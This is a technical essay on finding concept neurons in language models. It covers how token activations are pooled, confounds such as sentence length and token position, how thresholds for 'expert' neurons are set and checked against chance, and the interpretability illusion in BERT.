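How often tokenizers split words depends on the language. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) found that multilingual BERT's tokenizer split 14 percent of English words in their data, 67 percent of Finnish words and 76 percent of Korean words. A word-level search needs a rule for giving each split word a single activation. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) use the activation of the last piece, while Antverg and Belinkov average over all the pieces.

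The choice between a word's first and last piece can make a large difference. Ács and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict grammatical attributes from multilingual BERT. For the case of Finnish nouns, with twelve possible answers, accuracy was 33.0 percent using the first piece and 90.7 percent using the last. This makes sense because Finnish marks case at the end of the word. The first piece did better on only one task, predicting the case of Arabic nouns, at 76.5 percent against 73.3. These classifiers used a layer's whole vector, so the gap could be quite different for a single neuron.

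Another reason to prefer a word's last token in GPT-type models is that earlier tokens cannot use information from the rest of the word. Even at the last token, the model needs several layers to combine this information. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the vector there usually became decodable as the full word after three to five layers. Some words took up to 15 layers, and 23 percent of the multi-token words never became decodable.

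Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this assembly in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by splitting words that are normally one token into two pieces and comparing the result with the model's representation of the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, attention in the second layer carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and that layer's feed-forward block combines it with the last piece. Across twelve models, assembly took one to five layers with rotary position encodings and five to ten with learned absolute ones, which the GPT-2 design uses. Assembly can also fail. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of a new word.

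In the first few layers, a neuron's activation on the last piece of a word may be a response to that fragment rather than to the whole word. If a tokenizer splits "sparrow" into "spar" and "row", a neuron for boats could activate on "row" in a sentence about birds. Averaging over the pieces can hide a strong response, since an activation of 6 on one of three pieces becomes 2 if the other two are 0. A simple check is to repeat the search with only single-token words, although this excludes most rare words.

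### Turning a sentence into one number

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists formulas for pooling a probe's scores over tokens, and the same formulas work for a neuron's activations. The mean is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_n(x,t)$, the maximum is $\max_t a_n(x,t)$, and the final-token rule keeps only $a_n(x,T)$. The maximum of rolling means is a compromise that averages the activations in every window of a fixed number of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

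Suppose neuron P has an activation of 6.0 on one token of a 20-token sentence and zero on the others, while neuron Q has 0.5 on all 20. The table also shows a 60-token sentence in which P is active on only one token. The token that activates P is not the last one in either sentence.

| Pooling rule | P, 20 tokens | Q, 20 tokens | P, 60 tokens | Q, 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.1 | **0.5** |
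| Maximum | **6.0** | 0.5 | **6.0** | 0.5 |
| Maximum of 5-token means | **1.2** | 0.5 | **1.2** | 0.5 |
| Final token | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | **0.5** |

The mean puts Q first and the maximum puts P first. Neither is wrong. P looks like a neuron for a word, and Q could be a neuron for something that runs through the whole sentence, such as its tone. (Like neuron A in the previous section, Q could also be at the same level on all text.)

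BERT-type models offer another option, a special classification token at the front of every input that draws on the whole sentence through attention. Sajjad and colleagues note that researchers use it for models trained further on a specific task. GPT-2 has no such token, and one at the front would be useless because GPT-2's attention doesn't extend to later tokens. The nearest equivalent is the final token, where *Psychological Concept Neurons* measures activations. Using either token restricts the search to neurons that are active at that one position. A neuron that responds only at "robin" in the middle of a sentence would score zero, even if later layers use its output to work out what the sentence is about.

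### Sentence length

In the 60-token sentence, P's mean falls from 0.3 to 0.1 though its response to the concept is unchanged. Suau and colleagues use the maximum "to be invariant to length", and it is for P, but the expected maximum of random noise rises with length because more tokens give more chances of a high activation. If a neuron's activations are independent random draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean with 20 tokens and 2.3 with 60.

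Differences in sentence length can have a large effect on ranking when each sentence is scored by its maximum activation. If every positive sentence has 60 tokens and every negative one has 20, a pair of one positive and one negative sentence has 80 activations. If the activations are pure noise, the highest is equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the positive sentence with probability 60/80. Every such neuron therefore gets an AUC of 0.75 for the concept, even though it responds to nothing. With 25 tokens against 20, the AUC is still 0.56. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent and ties are rare, but it does not assume a normal distribution. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the exact numbers will differ.

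The mean avoids this bias because its expected value under noise is the same at any length. But longer sentences make a diffuse signal easier to detect with the mean and a concentrated one harder. If the background noise at each token has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean over $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.22 at 20 tokens and 0.13 at 60. The mean for P, whose signal is concentrated, is then 1.3 of these standard deviations above the background in the short sentence and 0.8 in the long one. For Q, whose signal is diffuse, it rises from 2.2 to 3.9.

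The token that many models add at the start of an input can cause a worse problem. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, left it out of one count because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. In a GPT-type model this token attends only to itself, so a neuron has the same activation there in every sentence. If that activation is 40 and the rest are near zero, max pooling returns 40 for every sentence and hides any response to the concept. Mean pooling returns 2.0 for 20 tokens and 0.67 for 60, so the neuron appears to detect short sentences. Leaving the token out solves both problems. The same goes for padding, the filler tokens that bring sentences in a batch to equal length.

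The positive and negative sets should therefore have matching sentence lengths under either rule. A researcher can sort sentences into narrow length bands and draw equal numbers of positives and negatives from each. Scoring sentence length as if it were a neuron also helps. If length alone has an AUC of 0.65 for "bird", a neuron with 0.70 is not interesting. The main text of Suau and colleagues' paper describes limits on the number of sentences per concept but does not mention matching their lengths, so length may have affected some of the scores.

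### What experiments on pooling have found

The strongest evidence for using the maximum comes from Goldberg and colleagues. They studied concept vectors, directions in a layer's activation space fitted to labelled examples. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the concept vector. For each concept, they pooled the token scores in several ways and measured how well a threshold on each result detected texts with the concept. The table gives their F1 scores (a balance of precision and recall, where 1 is best) for Llama 3.2 11B Vision on three text datasets. The sample-level embedding serves as a classification token.

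| Dataset | Maximum | Sample-level embedding | Mean | Final token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | **0.64** | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| El Capitan | **0.70** | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| GoEmotions | **0.45** | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The final token did no better than a token picked at random. Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold and found that, for most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of activations on the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold. They call the tokens with these activations SuperActivators. Many of the other tokens annotators had marked as part of the concept were indistinguishable from tokens outside it.

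The same may be true of neurons, because before the nonlinearity a neuron's activation is also a dot product, with the row $k_i$ as its fixed direction. But that direction is learned for the model's training objective, whereas a concept vector is fitted to the labels. A high threshold also gave little or no advantage for sparse autoencoder features, probably because those features are rarely active to begin with. ReLU neurons may fall between concept vectors and sparse autoencoder features, but these experiments leave the question open.

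Other studies got better results with other rules. Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from financial texts. The final token gave their best environmental result, and the maximum gave their best social and governance results. They had placed each sentence inside a fixed statement that directed the model to the topic, which may have improved the final-token results. In a separate test, they built paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about the concept, and the probe's mean-pooled score tracked that number well. The mean is probably the better choice for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic, while the maximum is better suited to detecting whether the topic appears at all.

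*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared token choices for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Averaging over the response tokens worked best on data unlike the training data. The last response token did about as well as the average on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data, where it was roughly as good as a random response token. Averaging over very long inputs again dilutes the signal, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, switched to a maximum to keep short harmful passages from being averaged away.

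All of these results concern directions or classifiers over many neurons rather than single neurons, but they agree that the final token is a risky default for ordinary text. Whether the mean or the maximum works better depends on how the concept appears in text, and computing both takes little extra effort. If a neuron ranks near the top of one list and far down the other, the difference shows whether its response is concentrated on a few tokens or spread out.

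### Finding the word instead of its meaning

The typical false candidate in a word-level search is a neuron that responds to a particular token whatever it means. Voita and colleagues found many of these in OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. They counted a neuron as token-detecting if it met three conditions:

1. Between one and five tokens cover at least 95 percent of its activations.
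2. Each token assigned to the neuron activates it at least 95 percent of the time that token appears.
3. The tokens that pass the second test still account for at least 95 percent of the neuron's activations.

The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons, all in the first half of the network. The tokens in a group were mostly variants of one word, such as forms with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. A neuron of this kind for "bank" would do very well in a word-level search for financial institutions if most of the positive words were "bank", but it would respond just as strongly to a river bank.

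A related problem is that probes trained on words can memorise them. Durrani and colleagues check for this with a standard test, in which they give every distinct word a random label and train the probe again. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels has memorised words. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, the probe scored 14 points higher on real labels than on random ones with all 9,984 neurons, and 32 points higher with the best 400, so the smaller set left less room for memorising. Antverg and Belinkov saw the problem most clearly in part-of-speech tasks, where a few very common words, such as pronouns, make up much of the data.

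Common words can dominate a mean difference, even though it can't memorise a vocabulary. In a search for country names, 60 of the 100 positive examples might be "China", with the other 40 spread over 19 countries. A neuron that outputs 5.0 on "China" and zero on everything else then averages 3.0 on the positives, so it looks like a good country neuron. Averaging within each country first, and then across the 20 countries, lowers this to 0.25. The researcher can also rank neurons on half of the names and score the top ones on the other half. Neither method helps with a word that has two meanings, which requires examples of the token in another role. Wilam's study of code includes such a control.

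### Finding something else in the sentence

A neuron found by searching at sentence level can respond to anything that tends to occur in the positive sentences. For "bird", this might be a companion word such as "nest" or the general topic of wildlife. With max pooling, a companion word is easy to detect because the program can also record which token had the highest activation. If that token is "nest" in most positive sentences, "bird" is the wrong name for the neuron. Mean pooling doesn't identify a token in this way. With either method, it helps to include closely matched negatives, such as sentences about other animals.

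Length and position are harder to notice, since nobody reading the sentences would think of them. Voita and colleagues found OPT neurons whose activity depends mainly on where a token is in the input. They recorded how often each neuron was on at each of $T = 2{,}048$ positions and computed the mutual information between being on and the position:

$$I_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

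Here $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is on at position $p$, and $f$ is its overall rate. A neuron that is on equally often at every position scores zero. One that is always on at half of the positions and always off at the rest scores $\log 2$, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.05. Some of the neurons above it behaved the same way on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, and ten in the second layer of the smallest model divided the full range of positions among them. The patterns were less clear-cut in larger models.

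A neuron that is active from position 40 onwards will activate in every 60-token sentence but in no 20-token sentence, so under max pooling it separates long sentences from short ones perfectly. If the bird sentences come from an encyclopedia and the others are shorter chat messages, it will look like a bird neuron. Position can also mislead a word-level search, for instance if the positive words are names that usually open a sentence.

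### The same word in two meanings

Suau and colleagues built a dataset that tests for these confusions directly. It has 1,344 "sense" concepts and 297 "homograph" concepts. For a sense concept, the positive sentences contain a keyword with one particular meaning, such as "chair" meaning a seat, and the negative sentences don't contain the keyword. For a homograph concept, the negatives contain the same keyword with a different meaning. For example, the positives use "chair" to mean a professorship and the negatives use it to mean a seat. A neuron that simply detects the token "chair" could get a nearly perfect score on the sense concept but would be at chance on the homograph concept.

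Suau and colleagues pooled each unit's activations by maximum and looked at the best AP that any single unit reached for each concept. In RoBERTa Large, a BERT-type model, most sense concepts had a unit with an AP above 0.90. The best scores for homograph concepts varied widely, and many were well below 0.90. The next table shows how many concepts passed the much stricter cut-offs that Suau and colleagues used to compare models.

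| Model | Sense concepts with AP of at least 0.997 (of 1,344) | Homograph concepts with AP of at least 0.985 (of 297) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24 | 4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 202 | 10 |
| BERT base | 14 | 17 |
| BERT large | 101 | 17 |
| RoBERTa base | 23 | 11 |
| RoBERTa large | 197 | 15 |

The two columns use different cut-offs, so they don't show that BERT base is better at homographs than at senses. Comparing models within a column is safer. From the smallest to the largest model in each family, the number of sense concepts grows seven- to ninefold, while the number of homograph concepts barely changes in absolute terms. The GPT-2 models find fewer homographs than the others, perhaps because they can only use the words before the keyword when they process it.

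The results fit the idea that most sense experts are only keyword detectors. So do the units' locations in GPT-2 Large, where units for sense concepts are most common in the early layers and few homograph units appear in the first blocks. But part of the gap could come from wrong labels, since Suau and colleagues describe their source data as weakly annotated, with inconsistencies. A wrong meaning label doesn't lower a keyword detector's score in the sense test, because the keyword is in all the positives and none of the negatives, but it harms every unit's score in the homograph test. With 500 sentences of each kind and one label in twenty wrong, a unit that always identified the correct meaning would get an AP of about 0.94 and fail the 0.985 cut-off. The actual error rate may be lower, but even a few wrong labels matter at such a strict cut-off.

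Passing the homograph test doesn't prove that a unit detects the word's meaning either. A neuron that responds to music in general would separate "note" in a score from "note" as a reminder by responding to the surrounding words. Some evidence from the same study suggests that high-ranking units often respond to this kind of context. Suau and colleagues took the top 1 percent of units for each concept in RoBERTa Large and measured how many each pair of concepts shared. The seat sense of "chair" overlapped most with "table", "bed" and "cup". The professorship sense overlapped more with "fellow", "director" and "member" than with the seat sense, which has the same keyword. So keyword detectors can't make up most of those lists. However, 1 percent is about 2,200 units, and the single best unit for either sense could still respond to the word "chair".

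## Choosing the threshold for an expert

The number of experts a model seems to have depends heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold, even when the units are ranked in the same way. To compare the two senses of "chair", Suau and colleagues took the top 1 percent of RoBERTa Large's 221,184 units, about 2,200 for each sense. Elsewhere in the same paper, they count only units with an AP of at least 0.95. Sense concepts then have a median of 7 experts, and most have fewer than 50.

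### Two kinds of threshold

The activation threshold determines whether a neuron counts as on for one example, while the score threshold determines whether it counts as an expert for the concept. With a score threshold of 0.95 AP, a neuron that scores 0.96 for "bird" is an expert and one that scores 0.94 is not. Changing the score threshold affects only how many neurons pass, but changing the activation threshold affects any score that counts how often a neuron is on.

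AP and AUC don't need an activation threshold, but using a neuron as a detector does. Suppose a neuron's activations are between 3.0 and 4.0 on bird sentences and between 1.0 and 2.5 on all others. Its AP is 1.00, but a threshold of zero would flag every sentence. Anyone using the neuron to detect bird sentences has to pick a threshold between 2.5 and 3.0 and should check it on fresh text.

Tang and colleagues' entropy score for language-specific neurons also needs an activation threshold, because it is calculated from how often a neuron is active in each language. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a neuron's activation is above zero on 60 percent of German tokens and on 50 percent of French and of Spanish ones. Its entropy is 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10 for three languages, so it looks unspecific. With a threshold of 1.0, the same neuron might be active on 30 percent of German tokens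 and 3 percent of the others, and its entropy falls to 0.57. The entropy falls because the neuron's strong activations are mostly in German, and the higher threshold no longer counts the weak ones.

A low threshold can also make a weak neuron look like an expert. A neuron that reaches 0.01 on many German tokens and stays at zero elsewhere has very low entropy but adds almost nothing to the output. The later *Language Arithmetics* also sets a minimum level of activity and a percentage of neurons to keep, so a count of "German neurons" means little without all three cut-offs.

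### Cutting at a fixed score

The simplest rule is a fixed score threshold, such as an AP of 0.95. Its main advantage is that it can return an empty list, which is the right answer when no single neuron tracks the concept. However, a fixed threshold requires a score that means the same thing for every concept, and AP doesn't meet this requirement because chance-level AP varies with the share of positives.

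Consider a neuron that is active on all $P$ positive sentences and on $F$ of the negatives, with no useful order among the sentences where it is active. Its AP is roughly

$$\text{AP} \approx \frac{P}{P+F}$$

With 1,000 positives and 100 negatives, this neuron can be active on 52 of the negatives and still reach 0.95, but with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, it can be active on only 5. Suau and colleagues' limits allow both designs, so the number of sentences in the source dataset could change how many experts a concept has.

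They used 0.95 mainly for display, because they considered the cut-offs from their model comparison (0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homograph concepts) too strict for that purpose. They chose those two by fitting them to benchmark results. For a threshold $\gamma$, they define a model's concept expertise as

$$\mathcal{X}_\gamma = \frac{\text{number of concepts whose best unit has AP} \ge \gamma}{\text{number of concepts}}$$

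They then looked for the $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1 at which $\mathcal{X}_\gamma$ best predicted how models perform after further training on GLUE and SQuAD, two sets of language tasks. They measured prediction by $r^2$, the squared correlation, averaged over the tasks. With the fitted cut-offs, and sense and homograph concepts combined, the average $r^2$ was 0.833. For model size it was 0.408, though model size predicted performance on SQuAD better than expertise did.

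The weak point is the small number of models. The study covers ten, but the correlations use only those with published results, five for the GLUE tasks and four for SQuAD. Two unrelated quantities have an expected $r^2$ of 0.25 with five points and 0.33 with four, and searching for the best $\gamma$ raises these values further. To test robustness, Suau and colleagues randomly split the tasks ten times and fitted $\gamma$ to each part. The two fitted values differed by only about 0.0004 for senses and 0.003 for homographs. But performance on one task predicts performance on another with an average $r^2$ of 0.826, so two groups of tasks would probably give similar values of $\gamma$ anyway. Leaving out one model at a time would be a harder test.

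Even if the correlation holds up, it only supports using 0.997 as a cut-off for ranking models. It doesn't show that a neuron with an AP of 0.997 is a better "bird" neuron than one with 0.98. At this level, AP depends on very few sentences. The next table shows the AP of a neuron that ranks one negative sentence first but everything else correctly.

| Positive sentences | AP with one negative in first place |
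|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 |
| 500 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 |

All three fail the cut-off of 0.997. The sentence responsible might even be about birds, but be mislabelled or use "robin" instead of the keyword. A mistake at the bottom of the list lowers AP much less. With 500 sentences of each kind, a neuron that ranks one bird sentence last but makes no other mistake still has an AP of 0.999. A very high AP cut-off therefore selects neurons with no false alarms among their strongest activations, but leaves more room for missed examples.

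### Keeping a fixed number

Another rule is to keep the top 50 neurons, or the top 1 percent. This makes sense if concepts have roughly equal numbers of experts, or if the researcher needs lists of equal length. But it returns just as many neurons when few score highly. In RoBERTa Large, the top 1 percent is 2,212 units, and for a sense concept with the median number of experts, only 7 of those have an AP of 0.95 or more. The overlap that Suau and colleagues found between "chair" and "table" may therefore come mostly from units that would fail their stricter rule.

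Overlaps are easier to interpret when the lists are the same length. Two random lists of 2,212 units would share about 22, so a much larger overlap needs an explanation. Lists cut at a fixed score can differ greatly in length, and this limits how high their Jaccard similarity can be. Jaccard similarity, the usual measure of overlap, is the number of shared units divided by the number in either list. If one concept has 7 experts and another has 50, their similarity can't exceed 7/50, or 0.14, even when all 7 are among the 50.

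### Checking thresholds against human judgements

*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *ExpertLens*, compared score thresholds using word pairs that crowd workers had rated for similarity. For each word, the researchers had a language model write sentences, half from stories and half from factual descriptions. They used 400 of these as positives and 1,000 sentences written for other words as negatives. They then found each word's experts in three sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research, at AP thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At a good threshold, the overlap between two words' experts should follow the human ratings, so "cat" should share more experts with "dog" than with "daffodil".

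The models matched human judgments best at a threshold of 0.5. Over 1,000 test pairs, the Spearman correlation (which compares only the order of the pairs) was 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for 1 billion and 0.79 for 12 billion. The correlation between humans was 0.84. Comparing the models' final-layer vectors for single words gave at most 0.25. The final version of *ExpertLens*, published in 2026, reports that the models agree with humans as well as humans agree with each other.

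This is good evidence that expert lists contain information about meaning, but weaker evidence for 0.5 as a threshold. The sweep didn't test values below 0.5, so the best threshold could be lower. Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared the full lists of AP values without a threshold and got very similar correlations. They conclude that it mainly matters whether a neuron's AP is above or below 0.5, which they read as the line between positive and negative association with the concept. That would be right for AUC, but chance for AP with 400 positives and 1,000 negatives is 400/1,400, or about 0.29, so a neuron with an AP of 0.4 is also positively associated. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, about half of all uninformative neurons would pass a threshold of 0.5.

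The decline at higher thresholds occurs because small models have few neurons with a high AP, so many pairs of words share none. Those pairs all get a similarity of zero, whether or not people consider the words alike. A low threshold avoids this by accepting neurons that are far from specific. By the formula above, a neuron that is active on all 400 positives and on 400 of the 1,000 negatives has an AP of about 0.5. It might respond to animals, or to anything outdoors. Such neurons are useful for measuring how similar "cat" and "dog" are, but they are too general to be labeled "cat".

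The threshold also affects where experts are found. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, neurons that pass 0.5 generally become more common with depth in the feed-forward layers. At 0.9, Fedzechkina and colleagues found more of them in earlier layers, as Suau and colleagues had with their stricter cut-offs. This may be because many of the neurons that pass a strict threshold detect keywords, while neurons that respond to a broader subject need more context. Two studies may therefore disagree about where experts are only because they used different thresholds.

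### How high an uninformative neuron can score

A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that match the labels by luck. For AUC, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. The figures below are illustrative calculations from standard formulas, not experimental results.

A neuron that has nothing to do with the concept has an expected AUC of 0.5. With $m$ positive and $n$ negative examples and no ties, the standard deviation around that value is

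$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

For 100 positives and 100 negatives, this is 0.041. One uninformative neuron will therefore rarely get above 0.6. But GPT-2 Large has 414,720 units, and the largest of that many independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best of them would reach

$$0.5 + 4.7 \times 0.041 \approx 0.69$$

With 12 positives and 48 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.094 and the same calculation gives 0.94. The normal approximation overestimates this value for such a small sample, and the exact distribution gives about 0.90. Even so, a researcher with 60 examples could find a neuron that looks like an excellent bird detector in a model that has no bird neurons.

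Adding sentences lowers the highest score an uninformative neuron gets by chance much more than reducing the number of neurons does. With 200 sentences of each kind, that score drops from 0.69 to 0.64. Real neurons are correlated, so 414,720 of them give fewer independent chances of a high score, but even 10,000 independent neurons would lower the maximum only from 0.69 to 0.66. Searching for low activations as well as high ones doubles the number of chances and raises the maximum only from 0.69 to 0.70.

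The same reasoning gives the number of uninformative neurons that would pass a given threshold. The table assumes that none of the 414,720 neurons is related to the concept.

| AUC threshold | Expected to pass, 100 positives and 100 negatives | Expected to pass, 400 positives and 1,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 46,000 | 710 |
| 0.60 | 3,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.65 | 51 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | fewer than 1 |

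These averages hold even if the neurons are correlated, although correlated neurons will tend to pass or fail together. If a search with 100 sentences of each kind finds 500 neurons above 0.65, about 50 of them are probably there by luck, which may be acceptable for a list of candidates. If the search finds only 60, luck could account for most of them.

AP has no equally simple exact formula, but for large samples its standard deviation under chance is approximately $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the share of positives and $N$ the total number of examples. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' design this is 0.012, so their loosest threshold, 0.5, is about 18 standard deviations above the chance level of 0.29. It accepts unspecific neurons, but practically none that reach it by chance. Luck is a bigger risk when the set is lopsided. With 1,000 positives and 100 negatives, the chance level is 0.91,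 and the best of RoBERTa Large's 221,184 units could get close to 0.95 by luck. The average concept in Suau and colleagues' dataset has about 1,500 sentences, so few can be this lopsided, but some of the experts found for concepts near this extreme may be due to luck.

### Setting the cut with a null

Instead of relying on a formula, a researcher can measure what luck produces in the model itself. This gives a null, a set of scores from a search in which the concept has been made meaningless. The most direct way is to shuffle the labels:

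1. Keep every activation as it is, and reassign the labels "bird" and "no bird" to the sentences at random, in the same numbers.
2. Score every neuron against the new labels and write down the highest score.
3. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
4. Set the threshold at a value that only 5 percent of the highest scores exceed.

If no neuron is related to the concept, the chance that at least one neuron passes this threshold is about 5 percent. The method works for any score and any ratio of positives to negatives. It also accounts for correlations between neurons, since every neuron gets the same shuffled labels in each round. The model doesn't have to run again. If several sentences come from one document, the researcher should shuffle whole documents, because sentences from the same source resemble each other and shuffling them individually would set the threshold too low.

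Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, used a baseline of this kind to study what neurons important for recognising repeated segments respond to in protein models, where each token is an amino acid. Their concepts included each of the 20 standard amino acids and 110 groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. They computed every neuron's AUC for every concept and labelled the neuron with the concept that gave the highest AUC. For the baseline, they replaced each concept's tokens with an equally large random set of tokens, scored the neurons again and recorded each neuron's highest AUC. The baseline is needed because the highest of more than 130 AUCs will be above 0.5 even for a neuron that responds to none of the concepts. Almost all of the real neurons scored far above the random level.

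That result rules out luck for those neurons, but a baseline of random tokens is easy to beat when the dataset is large. If 10,000 of 200,000 tokens are concept tokens, the standard deviation of a chance AUC is 0.003. A neuron with an AUC of 0.52 would be well outside the range expected by chance, yet it would rank a concept token above a non-concept token only 52 percent of the time. Comparison with a null can show that a relationship exists, but the researcher has to decide separately how strong it must be.

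Pomerants and colleagues therefore used a higher threshold of 0.75 when they counted neurons for certain biological concepts and compared the importance of different groups. For a few very specific concepts, such as the token that marks the start of a sequence, they required 0.99, because neurons with lower scores didn't reliably show the expected pattern. A neuron can reach an AUC of 0.75 by detecting only half of a concept. Suppose a concept consists of two equally common amino acids, and a neuron detects only one of them and is random on everything else. It scores 1 on half of the concept's tokens and 0.5 on the other half, which averages to 0.75. Pomerants and colleagues would label that neuron with the single amino acid, for which its AUC is 1, but only because that concept is also on their list. If they searched only for the pair, the neuron would count as an expert for both.

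Shuffling the labels at random also removes whatever topic, style and perhaps typical length the real bird sentences share. A neuron that responds to long sentences can therefore easily beat the shuffled null if the bird sentences are long. A comparison with other real concepts is stricter. If a neuron's AP is 0.90 for "bird" and between 0.85 and 0.92 for "chair", "law" and most other concepts with similar sets of sentences, it isn't specific to birds. But some of the other concepts, such as "wing" or "nest", will be related to birds, and a high AP on those shouldn't count against the neuron.

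Fedzechkina and colleagues ran two comparisons that show how much the baseline can depend on the choice of random concepts. In the largest Pythia model, 42 percent of the experts (at an AP of 0.5) shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". When they replaced the four animals with unrelated concepts such as "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red", the figure was 0.6 percent. When they used a group of related concepts instead, such as four kinds of clothing, it was 8 percent. The related groups gave the higher baseline in eight of the ten domains they tested. The 42 percent is far above both baselines, but for a weaker effect the choice of baseline could change the conclusion.

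### Scoring candidates on new sentences

The best way to catch neurons that score well by chance is to keep some sentences out of the search. The researcher ranks all neurons on one part of the data, picks a few candidates, and scores those again on the rest. An uninformative neuron that reached 0.69 on the first part should have an AUC close to 0.5 on the second, while a real bird neuron should keep most of its score. Suau and colleagues use the same sentences to pick a concept's best unit and to compute the AP that counts towards the threshold, which makes the best scores slightly too high on average.

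Testing candidates on held-out sentences also lowers the score that a neuron needs. With 100 sentences of each kind and 414,720 neurons, the AUC has to be above about 0.71 to keep the chance of even one false expert below 5 percent. If only 20 candidates are tested on a second set of the same size, an AUC of 0.61 on that set is enough. However, holding out sentences leaves fewer for the search, so the search may miss a moderately good neuron.

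The researcher should split the sentences so that those from the same article stay in the same part. In a word-level search, all examples of the same word should also stay together, unless the aim is to find a neuron for that word. Sentences written by a language model need particular care because stock phrases can recur throughout the set. Held-out sentences from the same source will have the same faults as the first ones. For example, a neuron that responds to sentence length could pass both rounds with nearly the same score, and probably only sentences from a different source would reveal the problem.

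## Reading the sentences that activate a candidate most

Held-out sentences can confirm that a neuron separates bird sentences from the other sentences a researcher collected, but they don't show how it responds to other kinds of text. To test that, the researcher runs the reverse check, a concept search on the candidate. The researcher sorts a large, varied corpus by the neuron's activation and checks whether the top 20 or so sentences have birds in common.

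### High on birds, higher on something else

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentences, and a candidate for "bird" behaves as follows (all numbers invented).

| Kind of sentence | Number | Activation | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 2,000 | about 8 | 1 to 2,000 |
| Birds | 1,000 | about 3 | 2,001 to 3,000 |
| Everything else | 97,000 | about 0 | 3,001 to 100,000 |

A search with 500 bird sentences and 500 others gives this neuron an AP of 1.00 if none of the others is legal text. If 10 are legal text, the AP is 0.92, the AUC is 0.98 and the mean difference is 2.84. But the highest-ranked bird sentence in the full corpus is 2,001st, so someone reading the top 20 would see only legal text.

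The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The search measures recall, the share of bird sentences that activate the neuron highly, while reading the top of the list measures precision, the share of highly activating sentences that are about birds. If an activation above 2 counts as high, recall is 100 percent and precision is 33 percent. None of the top 20 sentences is about birds.

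The sentences that activate a neuron most can fit an overly broad concept as well as the correct one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pets. Of six images, the neuron is on for a dog, a cat and another dog, and off for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three active images all show animals, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. Measuring how often the neuron is on when the concept is present has the opposite weakness, since the narrower concepts "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". The overlap score (IoU) is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

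Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scores. One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random to imitate a name that is too narrow, and the other adds labels to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five passed, including the overlap score and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as AP. AUC and the mean difference failed. AUC has trouble with rare concepts. If a neuron perfectly detects a concept that appears in 1 percent of inputs, deleting half of the labels lowers its AUC only from 1.00 to 0.997, but lowers its AP to about 0.5.

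### The interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about top sentences comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT base: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final layer's 768 values at the classification token, each of which is a neuron in the broad sense.

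The sentences that activated neuron 221 most had a clear theme in each corpus, but the theme differed between corpora. Any one list alone would have supported a confident label. The top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

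To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Some sets were the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 values, and the rest were drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether it was a top ten or a random draw.

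| What the annotators read | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
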